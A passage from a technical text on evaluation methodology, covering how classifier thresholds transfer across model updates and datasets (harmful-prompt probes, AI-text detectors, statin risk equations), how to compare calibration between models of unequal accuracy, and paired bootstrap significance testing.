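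| Sentence-level method | Biographies: own threshold | Biographies: borrowed | Science and geography: own threshold | Science and geography: borrowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implied by the whole answer | 0.625 | 0.403 | 0.699 | 0.392 |
| Implied by the closest sentence | 0.601 | 0.312 | 0.699 | 0.209 |

On the biographies, the first method in the table ranks sentences better than the method the threshold came from (AUROC 0.72 against 0.67), but appears far worse when it uses that threshold. This is probably because the other method's similarity scores are high for nearly everything. They are rescaled from a cosine, which runs from −1 to 1, so even two answers with nothing in common get 0.5. A threshold that suits such scores rejects most of what the other two methods would accept. Reusing thresholds in the opposite direction led to a loss of at most 0.03. For methods that score single claims,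 the largest loss was about 0.09.

Thresholds seemed to transfer well between the two sets of prompts when the method stayed the same. F1 fell by at most 0.028 for claims and 0.049 for sentences, and Bouchard and colleagues conclude that a threshold tuned in one domain will work in another with little loss.

That conclusion is too generous, because F1 barely changes with the threshold here. The positives are the true statements, and most claims are true. Accepting every claim gives a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of true claims, s, so F1 is 2s/(1 + s). With 69% of the biography claims true, that is about 0.81. On biographies, the method that checks whether other answers imply the claim got 0.840 with its own threshold and 0.812 with the one from science and geography, which is no better than accepting every claim. The best claim-level method on biographies fell from 0.847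 to 0.827, only slightly better than accepting every claim. On science and geography, accepting every claim gives about 0.85, which none of the tuned thresholds beat. Comparing results at a fixed false positive rate would be a better test of whether thresholds carry over.

### An updated model

Some developers screen prompts with a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations and scores how harmful the prompt seems. They may keep the same probe and threshold when they replace the language model with a newer version. Shire and Kim (2026) measured the effects of doing this in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*.

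They trained each probe on 4,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. Then they replaced the model with its successor and changed nothing else. They did this for 16 updates between public models, testing two of the updates on two collections of prompts, for a total of 18 tests. To reduce the noise in a 1% threshold, they split the harmless prompts 1,000 times into one part for setting the threshold and another for testing it, then averaged the results.

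The false positive rate at least doubled in 10 of the 18 tests and fell by at least half in one. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058. The table shows five of the tests. (The first and third rows use a different collection of prompts from the others, so recall is comparable only within a row.)

| Update | False positive rate, after ÷ before | Recall before | Recall after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
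|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, pretrained to instruction-tuned | 17.4 | 39.6% | 79.1% | 0.917 | 0.911 |
| OLMo-2-7B, pretrained to supervised fine-tuning | 5.9 | 71.0% | 89.8% | 0.973 | 0.976 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2 | 42.0% | 57.0% | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| OLMo-2-7B, supervised fine-tuning to DPO | 1.05 | 82.9% | 83.7% | 0.986 | 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 73.8% | 36.5% | 0.978 | 0.973 |

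In the first row, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The 17.4 is an average of ratios, so it differs from the ratio of these two averages.) Recall doubled, so someone who tracked only recall would have thought the update was an improvement. In the last row, the probe lost half of its recall. AUROC barely changed in either row.

A small shift in the scores can greatly change a threshold's false positive rate. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution. A threshold with a 1% false positive rate then lies 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. If an update raises every score, for harmful and harmless prompts alike, by half a standard deviation, the false positive rate rises to 3.4%. If it raises them by a full standard deviation, the rate rises to 9.2%, and AUROC stays the same in both cases.

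The same half-step would raise a 5% threshold to 12.6%, a smaller multiple. Shire and Kim's results fit this pattern, since with a 5% target, the rate at least doubled in only 5 of the 18 tests.

Real updates change the spread of the scores as well as their mean. Shire and Kim rescaled the old scores of harmless prompts to the mean and standard deviation of the new ones, then counted how many passed the threshold. In the second half of the study, this predicted the change in the false positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of 63 combinations of update and network layer, compared with 73.0% when they adjusted only the mean. Most of those combinations were easy to predict because the rate hardly changed. In the 22 where it did change, the two methods were within a factor of 1.5 in 77% and 41% of cases, respectively.

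The kind of update probably matters. The rate at least doubled in eight of the nine tests in the first half of the study, where nearly all the updates turned a pretrained model into an instruction-tuned one. It at least doubled in only two of the nine tests in the second half, which covered later training steps and new releases of models that mostly already followed instructions. The two halves also differed in their data and in whether the model was given a chat template, so the effect of the kind of update can't be isolated. The four later post-training steps of OLMo-2 and Tulu-3 all left the rate between 0.78 and 1.06 times its old value, so a threshold can still work after a small update.

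The overall rate of flagged prompts can change little even when the rate for one kind of prompt changes a lot. After the update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the probe flagged 1.17 times as many harmless prompts as before, but on XSTest, a set of safe prompts that sound dangerous, it flagged 2.2 times as many.

### Checking and resetting a threshold after an update

An evaluator who kept the harmless prompts used to set the old threshold can run them through the new model and count how many now score above that threshold. Across 156 combinations of update and layer, this check flagged 94% of the cases where the false positive rate had at least doubled or halved, and it correctly left 89% of the rest unflagged. A rule that flagged a case if AUROC fell by 0.05 or ended below 0.70 caught 2% of the cases where the false positive rate had changed that much.

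The repair uses the same prompts. Shire and Kim set a new 1% threshold on the new scores of 1,000 stored harmless prompts. In all nine tests of the first half, the average false positive rate came back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. Nobody had to label anything new. (These are averages over many divisions of the data. A single threshold set on 1,000 prompts rests on about ten of them and will often miss by more.)

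Resetting the threshold restores the false positive rate but not necessarily the recall. For the Mistral model in the first row of the table, recall at the reset threshold was 35.1%, below the 39.6% before the update. Recall had appeared to double at the old threshold only because the probe was allowed more false alarms. The probe had become slightly worse at strict thresholds, a change that AUROC can easily miss.

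Shire and Kim also tried to keep the old threshold by fitting a map from the new model's activations back to the old model's. This was more complicated and less reliable than moving the threshold. Both kinds of map they tried preserved the ranking, but the false positive rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all nine tests with one kind and in six of the nine with the other.

### New data

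New data can cause the same problem even when the model is unchanged. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood*, set thresholds for eight detectors of AI-written text using 2,000 human and 2,000 AI texts from the GEN benchmark, allowing at most 5% of the human texts to be flagged. On new texts from GEN, the false positive rates were between 3.50% and 5.40%. The rates were 2.80% to 9.85% on a second benchmark, HART, and 3.87% to 30.20% on a third, DetectRL-X, where five of the eight detectors exceeded 22%.

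The table shows four detectors. CPD is Tang and colleagues' own detector, and the log-likelihood detector measures the probability a language model assigns to the text. The last two columns compare recall on DetectRL-X at the threshold from GEN with recall at a threshold that gives 5% on DetectRL-X itself.

| Detector | Human texts flagged, GEN | Human texts flagged, DetectRL-X | AI texts caught, GEN threshold | AI texts caught, true 5% |
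|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 3.75% | 30.20% | 57.1% | 9.2% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 3.90% | 24.92% | 49.2% | 15.7% |
| Log-likelihood | 5.40% | 3.87% | 6.9% | 8.7% |
| CPD | 3.75% | 6.95% | 70.4% | 65.6% |

With the GEN thresholds, Binoculars seems to catch eight times as many AI texts as log-likelihood. At an actual false positive rate of 5%, the two catch about the same number, and both are nearly useless on this benchmark. A stable false positive rate doesn't show that a detector is good, because log-likelihood has one and catches almost nothing.

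How a detector combines its evidence affects how well its threshold works on another dataset. CPD scores every token and combines the scores into one number for the text. The threshold from GEN flagged 11.87% of the human texts in DetectRL-X when Tang and colleagues averaged the scores, but 6.53% when they divided the total by the square root of the number of tokens. An average over few tokens fluctuates more than one over many, so with averaging the false positive rate depends on the length of the texts. Dividing by the square root largely removes that dependence if the tokens' scores are roughly independent.

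A threshold's error rates can also change with the language. Tang and colleagues applied CPD's English threshold to human and AI texts in eight languages. It flagged 4.6% of the human texts in Chinese, 11.3% in Arabic and 11.8% in Spanish. It caught 70% of the AI texts in Spanish but only 23% in Arabic. The main problem in Arabic is that CPD ranks the texts poorly, with an AUROC of 0.65. A new threshold could bring the Arabic false positive rate back to 5%, but it would catch even fewer AI texts.

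### Remedies that use only unlabelled cases

Known negatives of the new kind are the best remedy, but many teams have only a stream of unlabelled cases. The usual idea is then to flag a constant share of cases by setting the threshold at a fixed quantile of the model's own scores.

Li (2026), in *Seeing the Options*, tested this on a model that looks at pictures of the elements on a web page and either picks the one to click or abstains if none fits. Across the saved versions from a single training run, the model abstained on between 27% and 94% of the positive cases, which here are the requests for which no element is right. When there was a right element, the model's accuracy at picking it stayed between 91% and 93%.

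Li traced the swings to drift in the overall level of the model's scores. The choice between elements depends only on the differences between their scores, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't affect it, and training barely constrains the overall level. But the decision to abstain depends on how the highest score compares with a nearly constant number, so the abstention rate changes as the overall level drifts.

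Li then applied a quantile rule, under which each version abstained on the 9.4% of requests where its own score for "none of these" was highest. Across 25 versions, the standard deviation of the abstention rate on the positive cases fell from 16.5 percentage points to 4.9. Using labelled data to choose a separate threshold for each version gave a standard deviation of 5.4 points, so the labels did not reduce it further. When Li carried the thresholds of eleven finished models over to two other test sets, the quantile rule reduced the spread between models by 61% on one and 65% on the other, compared with a fixed threshold.

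The rule made the models agree with each other, but their false positive rate was higher than intended. Li had chosen the 9.4% so that models would wrongly abstain on 5% of ordinary requests. On unfamiliar websites they wrongly abstained on 9.1%, only slightly below the 9.7% with a fixed threshold. Ordinary requests were harder there, and only 4.3% of all requests had no right element, compared with 6.1% before. Taking the quantile from the new websites' requests lowered the rate to 6.5%.

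The reason it can't be exact is simple arithmetic. If π is the base rate,

share flagged = (1 − π) × false positive rate + π × recall

Holding the left side constant keeps the false positive rate constant only if the base rate and recall also stay the same. The method works well for comparing two models scored on the same cases because the base rate is the same for both. Different datasets may have different base rates.

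In Shire and Kim's results, keeping the share of traffic flagged constant across an update gave 0.98 to 1.09 times the target false positive rate when 1% of the traffic was harmful both before and after. When the harmful share rose to 5% at the same time as the update, recall fell to between 20% and 23% on one of the two collections of prompts. Keeping the flagged share constant makes a filter more lenient when harmful use rises. For example, suppose a probe flags 1% of harmless prompts and catches 40% of harmful ones. If 1% of the traffic is harmful, it flags about 1.4% of all prompts. If the harmful share rises to 5% and the probe may still flag only 1.4% of prompts, it can catch at most 28% of the harmful ones, even with no false positives.

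Aligning the whole distribution of scores, or of the inputs behind them, relies on the same assumption. The probes in this study first standardise their inputs, using the mean and standard deviation of training prompts, half of which were harmful. Shire and Kim re-estimated the mean and standard deviation after each update and kept the old threshold. The false positive rate was 1.0 to 1.7 times its target when the reference set was again half harmful, but 5 to 24 times its target when the reference set was ordinary traffic, only 1% of it harmful. In eight of the nine tests with ordinary traffic, this was worse than making no adjustment, because the method corrected for the scarcity of harmful prompts as if the new model had caused the difference.

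Something similar probably happened with a model that detects anomalies in computer logs. In *Lev-3B*, Betthauser, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained it on logs from three supercomputers and tested it on logs from HDFS, a file storage system absent from its training data. Neither a threshold from the supercomputer logs nor one aligned to the unlabelled HDFS scores worked on HDFS, so they kept the threshold at 0.5.

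In the familiar development data, 17.9% of the sessions were anomalous, compared with about 2.9% in HDFS. The HDFS figure follows from the calibration error of 0.149 that Betthauser and colleagues report for a constant forecast of 17.9%. If a threshold flagged 17.9% of the HDFS sessions, at least five in six of the flagged sessions would be normal.

The model also ranked sessions less accurately on HDFS, so knowing the right base rate would not have solved the problem. It gave a probability of 0.1 or less to 2,105 anomalous sessions, roughly 60% of all the anomalies, but also to more than 100,000 normal sessions. A threshold low enough to catch most of the anomalies would therefore flag many normal sessions as well. An evaluator in this position needs labelled cases from the new source, initially to find out whether any threshold is worth using.

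### The same 7.5% line with a new heart risk model

American cardiologists recently faced this problem. Since 2013, US guidelines had used the pooled cohort equations to estimate a person's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke, and the usual threshold for recommending a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, was 7.5%. The equations overestimated risk in more recent populations, and in 2023 the American Heart Association published a replacement, PREVENT, based on newer data.

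Anderson, Wilson and Sussman (2024), in *Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease Risk Estimates Using the Predicting Risk of Cardiovascular Disease Events Equations*, applied both models to a national sample of adults aged 40 to 75. The average estimated risk was 8.0% with the old equations and 4.3% with PREVENT. If the 7.5% threshold stayed the same, the number of adults who qualify for a statin to prevent a first heart attack or stroke would fall from 45.4 million to 28.3 million. About 4 million of those who would no longer qualify were already taking a statin.

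*Projected Changes in Statin and Antihypertensive Therapy Eligibility With the AHA PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations* (Diao, Shi and colleagues, 2024) found that 53% of adults would move to a lower risk category and 0.4% to a higher one. It estimated that the resulting drop in treatment could lead to 107,000 more heart attacks and strokes over ten years.

Whether the threshold should change depends on why it was chosen. If doctors chose 7.5% because a statin's benefits outweigh its harms above that level of true risk, the threshold should stay, and the old equations had led doctors to recommend treatment for too many people. If they chose it because it picked out a group that trials had shown to benefit, the threshold should change so that it still picks out roughly that group. Anyone who sets the new threshold to flag the same share of people as before is assuming the second reason without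 having argued for it.

The 2025 US guideline on high blood pressure lowered the threshold for starting drugs in people with mildly raised pressure from a 10% risk on the old equations to 7.5% on PREVENT, though the outcome also changed, since the new figure includes heart failure. The 2026 guideline on cholesterol lowered the start of its intermediate risk category from 7.5% to 5%. Scaling the old threshold by the fall in the average estimate would have given about 4%, so the new one lies between the old number and the one that would have kept roughly the same patients above the threshold.

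## Comparing confidence when each model is graded on its own answers

Whether a message is harmful doesn't depend on which model scores it, so an evaluator can test models A and B on the same 200 positives and 800 negatives. Models don't share positives and negatives when each score is a model's confidence in its own answer. Suppose one model answers that the capital of Australia is Canberra, with a confidence of 0.7, and another answers Sydney, with 0.9. The question is a positive case for the first model, which is correct, and a negative case for the second. Over a whole test, each model has its own base rate (its accuracy) and its own negatives (its mistakes).

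### Ranking one's own errors

Evaluators often use AUROC to measure how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Ashukha and colleagues argue that these scores are not comparable between models, because each model's errors define a different classification problem. A model that fails only on very hard questions has different errors to detect from one that also fails on easy ones. Ashukha and colleagues accept the comparison when every model has to pick out the same items, such as images of a kind absent from its training data. Adversarial attacks can break this condition, because they alter each image to fool a particular model and the models then see different inputs.

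This comparison can mislead because a model's AUROC can rise when it gets more answers wrong. Suppose a model gives ten answers, ranked from 1 (least confident) to 10, and the answers at ranks 1 and 3 are wrong. Of the 16 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the right one has the higher confidence in 15, so the AUROC is 0.94. If the answer at rank 2 were also wrong, with the same confidence, every wrong answer would rank below every right one and the AUROC would be 1.

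Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, defend the measure and use it to compare 523 image classifiers of unequal accuracy. They reply fairly to an example of this kind that a real model's confidence would probably change if its answer did. They also say that the altered model is an improvement because it separates its right answers from its wrong ones perfectly. That is little help to users, because the altered version never has more right answers than the original, however many of the most confident answers they keep. If they keep seven, both versions are right every time. If they keep nine, the original has eight right and the altered version has seven.

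Real image classifiers show no such general tendency. Across the 523 classifiers, the rank correlation between AUROC and accuracy was only 0.03. For language models, the two seem to rise together. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) tested 14 chat models on five multiple-choice datasets and found a correlation of 0.83. No single adjustment for accuracy would fit both results.

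An own-answer AUROC still describes the system that people will use. In Plaut and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo and SOLAR 10.7B, both now outdated, had almost the same accuracy (67.3% and 67.2%) but AUROCs of 0.76 and 0.60. A team that wanted to pass doubtful questions to a person therefore had good reason to prefer GPT-3.5 Turbo. The figures don't show that GPT-3.5 Turbo was better at recognising errors in general, because SOLAR's errors may have been harder to recognise.

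### How accuracy changes ECE and the Brier score

Suppose two models give every answer a confidence of 0.9, but one is right 80% of the time and the other 60%. The last three columns split the Brier score into the parts introduced earlier.

| Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 60% | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.24 |

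Half of the difference in Brier scores comes from the uncertainty term. This term was the same for all models when they shared labels, but here it is a(1 − a), where a is each model's own accuracy. Recalibration can't remove it. If the models stated 0.8 and 0.6 instead of 0.9, both would be perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores would still differ, at 0.16 and 0.24.

The uncertainty term doesn't reliably favour the better model either. A model with an accuracy of 20% has the same 0.16 as one with 80%, and a model that got everything wrong and gave each answer a confidence of 0 would have a perfect Brier score. An own-answer Brier score therefore needs the accuracy beside it. (The Decision Score described earlier adds the accuracy in.)

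Higher accuracy lowers ECE only when models are overconfident. If both models' confidence were always 0.5, the more accurate one would have an ECE of 0.3 and the other 0.1. But language models are overconfident more often than not, so higher accuracy usually lowers ECE.

### Three ways to control for accuracy

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, regard accuracy as a confounder and propose a framework called ACE (accuracy-controlled evaluation) to remove its influence. They compared eight pairs of language models:

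- Three pairs matched a small model with a large one from the same family: Qwen2.5 with 7 and 72 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion, and GPT-OSS with 20 and 120 billion.
- Five pairs matched a model with itself at two levels of reasoning. Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters ran with and without reasoning, and the two GPT-OSS models ran with high and low effort.

The questions came from five datasets. TriviaQA and FreshQA test factual knowledge, MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond contain multiple-choice exam questions, and the LiveBench questions test reasoning. Yang and colleagues measured each model's confidence in three ways: as a number the model stated, as the probability it gave to "true" when shown its own answer, and as the share of ten sampled answers that matched the first.

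A larger lead in accuracy tended to go with a larger advantage in calibration error (ECE). Across the 40 combinations of pair and dataset, the correlation between the accuracy gap and the ECE gap was −0.670. Plaut and colleagues found no significant correlation between accuracy and calibration error (−0.21), but they had only 14 models. The 95% interval for their figure runs from about −0.67 to 0.36, so the two studies don't really conflict.

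ACE offers three remedies:

- **Shared outcomes:** keep only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong.
- **Reweighting:** give the more accurate model's wrong answers more weight and its right answers less, until its weighted accuracy equals the other model's. If the accuracies are a and b, with a the higher, each right answer counts b/a times and each wrong answer (1 − b)/(1 − a) times.
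- **Shared pool:** put both models' answers to each question into a pool, and have each model state how likely every answer in the pool is to be right.

The table shows what the remedies do to the ECE of the two Qwen2.5 models on TriviaQA, using stated confidence.

| | 7 billion parameters (41.4% right) | 72 billion parameters (71.7% right) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.328 | 0.206 |
| Shared outcomes | 0.270 | 0.276 |
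| Reweighted to 41.4% accuracy | 0.328 | 0.400 |
| Shared pool | 0.284 | 0.186 |

The large model leads clearly on the raw figures, falls slightly behind on shared outcomes, is well behind after reweighting and leads again on the shared pool. Yang and colleagues made 720 such comparisons across all pairs, datasets, confidence methods, remedies and both measures (ECE and the Brier score). The remedy reversed the raw ranking in 265 of them, or 37%. When they resampled the questions 2,000 times, 122 of the 265 reversals held in at least 95% of the resamples. Reversals were much less common when the two models' accuracies were within ten percentage points.

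The published figures for one of the eight pairs, GPT-OSS 20B against GPT-OSS 120B, seem to contain a mistake. The controlled figures in the tables are the same as those from comparing each model with its own low-effort version, even though the two kinds of comparison should use different shared questions, target accuracies and pools of answers. The 90 comparisons for this pair therefore probably don't control for accuracy as intended.

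### What the remedies do to calibrated models

Suppose one model gives every answer a confidence of 0.8 and is right 80% of the time, while another gives 0.6 and is right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so a fair comparison of calibration should find no difference. For the last row of the table, suppose also that the more accurate model is right on every question the other gets right. Out of 1,000 questions, both are then right on 600 and both wrong on 200, so accuracy on these 800 shared outcomes is 75%.

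| ECE | States 0.8, right 80% of the time | States 0.6, right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 0 | 0 |
| Reweighted to 60% accuracy | 0.20 | 0 |
| Reweighted to 80% accuracy | 0 | 0.20 |
| Shared outcomes | 0.05 | 0.15 |

Reweighting makes a perfectly calibrated model look miscalibrated, and which model is affected depends on the target accuracy. ACE reweights to the lower accuracy, which penalises the stronger model. Restricting the test to shared outcomes can also make a calibrated model look miscalibrated, but it penalises the weaker model more.

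This happens because both remedies select or weight answers by how they turned out. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes the same problem when people judge economists and weather services by the disasters they failed to predict. In the paper's simulation, one forecaster makes the best possible use of the available information, and another adds 2.5 to each of those forecasts. The biased forecaster's mean squared error is about ten times as large over all cases (6.96 against 0.67), but on the largest 5% of outcomes alone, the biased forecaster has the lower error (1.61 against 2.12). Lerch and colleagues advise against sorting cases by outcome, but it is safe to sort them by forecast, as a calibration curve does.

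Reweighting also stops the Brier score from being proper. To bring a model from 80% accuracy to 60%, each right answer counts 0.75 times and each wrong answer twice. For an answer with an 80% chance of being right, the expected penalty for stating p becomes

0.8 × 0.75 × (1 − p)² + 0.2 × 2 × p² = 0.6(1 − p)² + 0.4p²

This is lowest at p = 0.6, so the honest 0.8 does worse than 0.6.

The weights have the same effect as a change in base rate, so we can try the base-rate correction from earlier. It subtracts 0.98 from the logit of every confidence, which turns 0.8 into 0.6 and makes the calibrated model calibrated again. Of the two models that always state 0.9, the more accurate one has its confidence corrected to 0.77. Its ECE at 60% accuracy is then 0.17, compared with 0.30 for the other model, so it is still the better calibrated of the two, as it was in the raw figures.

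Yang and colleagues do not discuss calibrated models. The closest they come is assuming, in their reweighting, that a change in a model's accuracy would not change the distribution of its confidence in its right answers or in its wrong ones. A calibrated model violates this assumption because it would have to state lower probabilities if it were less accurate. Two calibrated models with different accuracies can satisfy it only if both always give a probability of 1 to right answers and 0 to wrong ones.

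So removing differences in accuracy from a comparison of calibration can hide differences in overconfidence. If two models both state 0.9, one that is right 60% of the time is more overconfident than one that is right 80% of the time, and anyone who relies on its number will be wrong more often.

Yang and colleagues make a stronger case when they question why a model is better calibrated. If a developer raises a model's accuracy from 60% to 80% and its confidence stays at 0.9, its ECE falls from 0.3 to 0.1. That drop is not evidence that the model has become better at judging its own answers. Some of the reported benefits of larger models and of reasoning may come from higher accuracy in the same way. Reporting mean confidence next to accuracy is enough to reveal this, without any reweighting.

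### Judging the same answers

The shared pool avoids the problem because every answer in it has one label, whichever model judges it, so the base rate is the same for both models. Nobody selects or weights the answers by whether they were right. A model that is calibrated on the pool has an ECE of zero, apart from sampling noise, even if it can answer few of the questions itself. AUROC, recalibration and proper scores then work as they did for harmful messages.

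The pool measures how well a model judges the answers it is given, including answers it would not have produced. This may differ from how well its confidence works on its own answers, which is what most users see. A model may also rate its own answers above better ones from elsewhere. For these reasons, Yang and colleagues treat the pool as a diagnostic and recommend reweighting as the default. But given what reweighting does to calibrated models, the pool seems the better choice for comparing models, with each model's raw figures on its own answers reported alongside.

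If the pool contains only answers from the two models being compared, each model's result depends on which model it is paired with. An evaluator comparing five models should have all five judge the same pool, ideally one that also includes some answers from other models.

### Matching questions by difficulty

Evaluators can also compare confidence on questions of similar difficulty. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) does this for languages instead of models, where the same problem arises because a model gets different questions right in different languages. Seven models with 7 to 32 billion parameters answered 500 multiple-choice questions in English and in translations into 16 African languages. They were about half as accurate in the African languages as in English. Their confidence, measured by token probabilities, was also much worse at separating correct answers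 from incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.60 compared with 0.82 in English.

Is the confidence worse in the African languages, or are the questions just harder for the models there? Grimbly varied the English questions used for the comparison:

| English questions used | African AUROC minus English AUROC |
|---|---|
| All questions | −0.216 |
| Only the hardest, as many as bring English accuracy down to the African level | +0.015 |
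| All questions, compared within ten levels of difficulty | −0.191 |

The difficulty of a question in this table is the share of 5,226 other models that got its English version wrong.

Matching the accuracies removes the gap, but only because confidence in English also predicts correctness poorly on hard questions. On the hardest tenth, the English AUROC was 0.54. Calibration error (ECE) in the African languages was 0.19 higher than in English over all questions, but 0.09 lower than on the hard English questions. The models got many of those hard questions wrong with high confidence.

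As a control, Grimbly discarded correct English answers at random until the accuracies matched. The gap in AUROC stayed the same, because AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate. For the same reason, ACE's reweighting can't change AUROC, although it can change ECE a great deal.

Comparing questions within levels of difficulty left between 54% and 91% of the gap, depending on which of two difficulty scores and three ways of weighting the levels was used. This doesn't prove that the models' confidence is worse in African languages, because questions of equal difficulty in English were not equally difficult in translation. Accuracy was lower in the African languages at almost every level, and the gap in AUROC was largest where the gap in accuracy was largest. Grimbly leaves the question open and recommends reporting both the raw and adjusted gaps and naming the difficulty score.

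Two models that answer the same English questions can also be compared this way, and the result should be easier to interpret because no translation is involved. Unlike selecting by outcome, this method doesn't use the tested models' right and wrong answers, provided the difficulty score comes from other models. Those models should not be close relatives of the ones being tested. In a wider analysis of ten models, seven of them from the Qwen family, Grimbly also scored difficulty by the other tested models' errors. On the hardest tenth of questions by that score, English accuracy was 16%, below the 25% expected from guessing, and the AUROC was 0.37, because scoring this way had selected questions on which related models make the same confident mistakes.

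### Comparing models at equal shares answered

People choosing between two systems usually care more about how many questions each can answer, and how often it will be right, than about whose confidence is better in the abstract. A common plot shows accuracy on the answers above each confidence threshold. Ashukha and colleagues object that models on different scales have different numbers of answers above the same threshold. They recommend *accuracy-rejection curves*, which they credit to Nadeem and colleagues (2009). The evaluator sorts each model's answers by confidence, removes the least confident 10%, 20% and so on, and plots the accuracy of the rest. Both models therefore answer the same number of questions at every point on the curve.

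Like AUROC, the curve depends only on the order of the confidences, but it also reflects accuracy, since its value when no questions are declined is the model's overall accuracy. The two models may decline different questions, which is fine if each declined question costs about the same to pass to a person.

Galil and colleagues give an example with two models that predict share prices. One is right 95% of the time, and its confidence is always 0.95. The other is right 40% of the time, but its confidence is 0.6 whenever it is right and 0.4 whenever it is wrong.

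| Share of questions answered | Accuracy of the model that always states 0.95 | Accuracy of the model that states 0.6 or 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 95% | 100% |
| 50% | 95% | 80% |
| 100% | 95% | 40% |

The model that always states 0.95 has the better ECE (0 against 0.4) but the worse AUROC (0.5 against 1). The curve shows that the less accurate model is better for an investor who needs predictions for at most 42% of the shares, and that the model that always states 0.95 is better for an investor who needs predictions for more of them.

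The curves of real models also cross. Among the 523 image classifiers, EfficientNet-V2-XL was more accurate overall than ViT-B/32-SAM, but its accuracy never rose above 95%, no matter how many images it declined to classify. ViT-B/32-SAM's accuracy was above 95% whenever it classified fewer than half of the images.

Reducing the curve to the area under it makes the comparison depend on accuracy again. Subtracting the best area possible at the model's accuracy doesn't fully remove this dependence. Galil and colleagues consider two models that give all their answers the same confidence, one with 20% accuracy and one with 80%. Neither model's confidence ranks its answers, yet the areas left after the subtraction, measured on the error rate, are about 0.32 and 0.18. A few points on the curve are more informative than the area.

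Galil and colleagues also found that temperature scaling improved the own-answer AUROC of most of their classifiers. When there are more than two answer options, the evaluator should therefore choose the temperature before drawing the curves.

An evaluator can also fix the accuracy that users need and compare the shares of questions that the models can answer. Grimbly set the limit at each model's English error rate. In the African languages, the models could then answer only 7.6% of the questions on average. A perfect ranking of the same answers would have allowed 50.8%, so low accuracy and poor ranking each account for about half of the shortfall. Platt scaling reduced the ECE in these languages from 0.43 to about 0.05, but the share that the models could answer stayed the same. (Grimbly chose these thresholds on the test answers themselves, not on held-out data.)

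If the penalty for a wrong answer is known, the evaluator can compare models by their total scores. Plaut and colleagues gave one point for a right answer and none for declining, and tested penalties of one and two points for a wrong answer. Under the two-point penalty, a model that answers everything and is right 60% of the time loses 0.2 points per question on average, so it would score higher by declining every question. They used 20 labelled questions to choose a confidence threshold below which the model declines, which substantially improved scores under both penalties.

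## Testing the difference and reporting it

On the 1,000 messages, model B's AUROC is 0.071 higher than model A's. Another 1,000 messages would give a different figure, so an evaluator has to check whether a lead of this size could be luck. Both models scored the same messages, so they share much of that luck. A sample with many hard messages lowers both AUROCs, and the difference between them varies less than it would if each model had its own sample. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a paired difference as

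√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

where SE_A and SE_B are the separate standard errors and r is the correlation between the two models' results. If the standard errors are equal and r is 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference, which is worth as much as doubling the number of test cases. (Miller's own example with r = 0.5 puts the saving at a third, but the formula gives a half.)

### Why overlapping intervals don't settle it

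Readers often check whether two models' separate 95% intervals overlap. Suppose the evaluator had only 250 messages with the same mix of scores. The standard errors would be about 0.0333 for A and 0.0264 for B, so A's interval would run from 0.755 to 0.885 and B's from 0.839 to 0.942. These overlap, but whether B's lead is clear depends on the correlation:

| Correlation between the two AUROCs | Standard error of the difference | 95% interval for B's lead |
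|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.042 | −0.013 to 0.154 |
| 0.5 | 0.030 | 0.011 to 0.130 |
| 0.8 | 0.020 | 0.031 to 0.110 |

With equal standard errors, separate intervals stop overlapping only when the difference reaches 3.9 standard errors. A paired test with a correlation of 0.5 needs only about half that difference for significance. If the intervals don't overlap, though, the difference is significant, as *Measuring Coverage in MNCH*, a guide to household health surveys, explains. This is because the standard error of a difference can never exceed the sum of the two separate standard errors. On the full 1,000 messages, the intervals are 0.787 to 0.853 for A and 0.865 to 0.917 for B, so B's lead is significant whatever the correlation.

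The example's tables are not enough to calculate the correlation, because they show how many messages got each score but not which messages did. A paired test needs each model's score for each case.

### The paired bootstrap

The bootstrap imitates drawing new samples by resampling the cases at hand, and it works for nearly any measure. *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026) describes the basic version, which uses the same resampled cases for every model. When the comparison involves recalibration or thresholds, the procedure is:

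1. Divide the labelled cases into a fitting part and a test part.
2. From each part, draw cases at random with replacement until the draw is as large as the part. Each drawn case brings its label and both models' scores.
3. Fit each model's recalibration map and set its threshold on the drawn fitting cases.
4. Apply them to the drawn test cases, compute the measure for both models and subtract.
5. Repeat 2,000 times and sort the differences. Cutting off the lowest 50 and the highest 50 leaves the 95% interval.

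An evaluator who uses cross-fitting should assign the folds before resampling cases with replacement. Otherwise, copies of one case can end up in both the fitting and the test folds. If the test's designers fixed the base rate, as in EDB-Bio, where half the hypotheses are true, it's better to resample positives and negatives separately.

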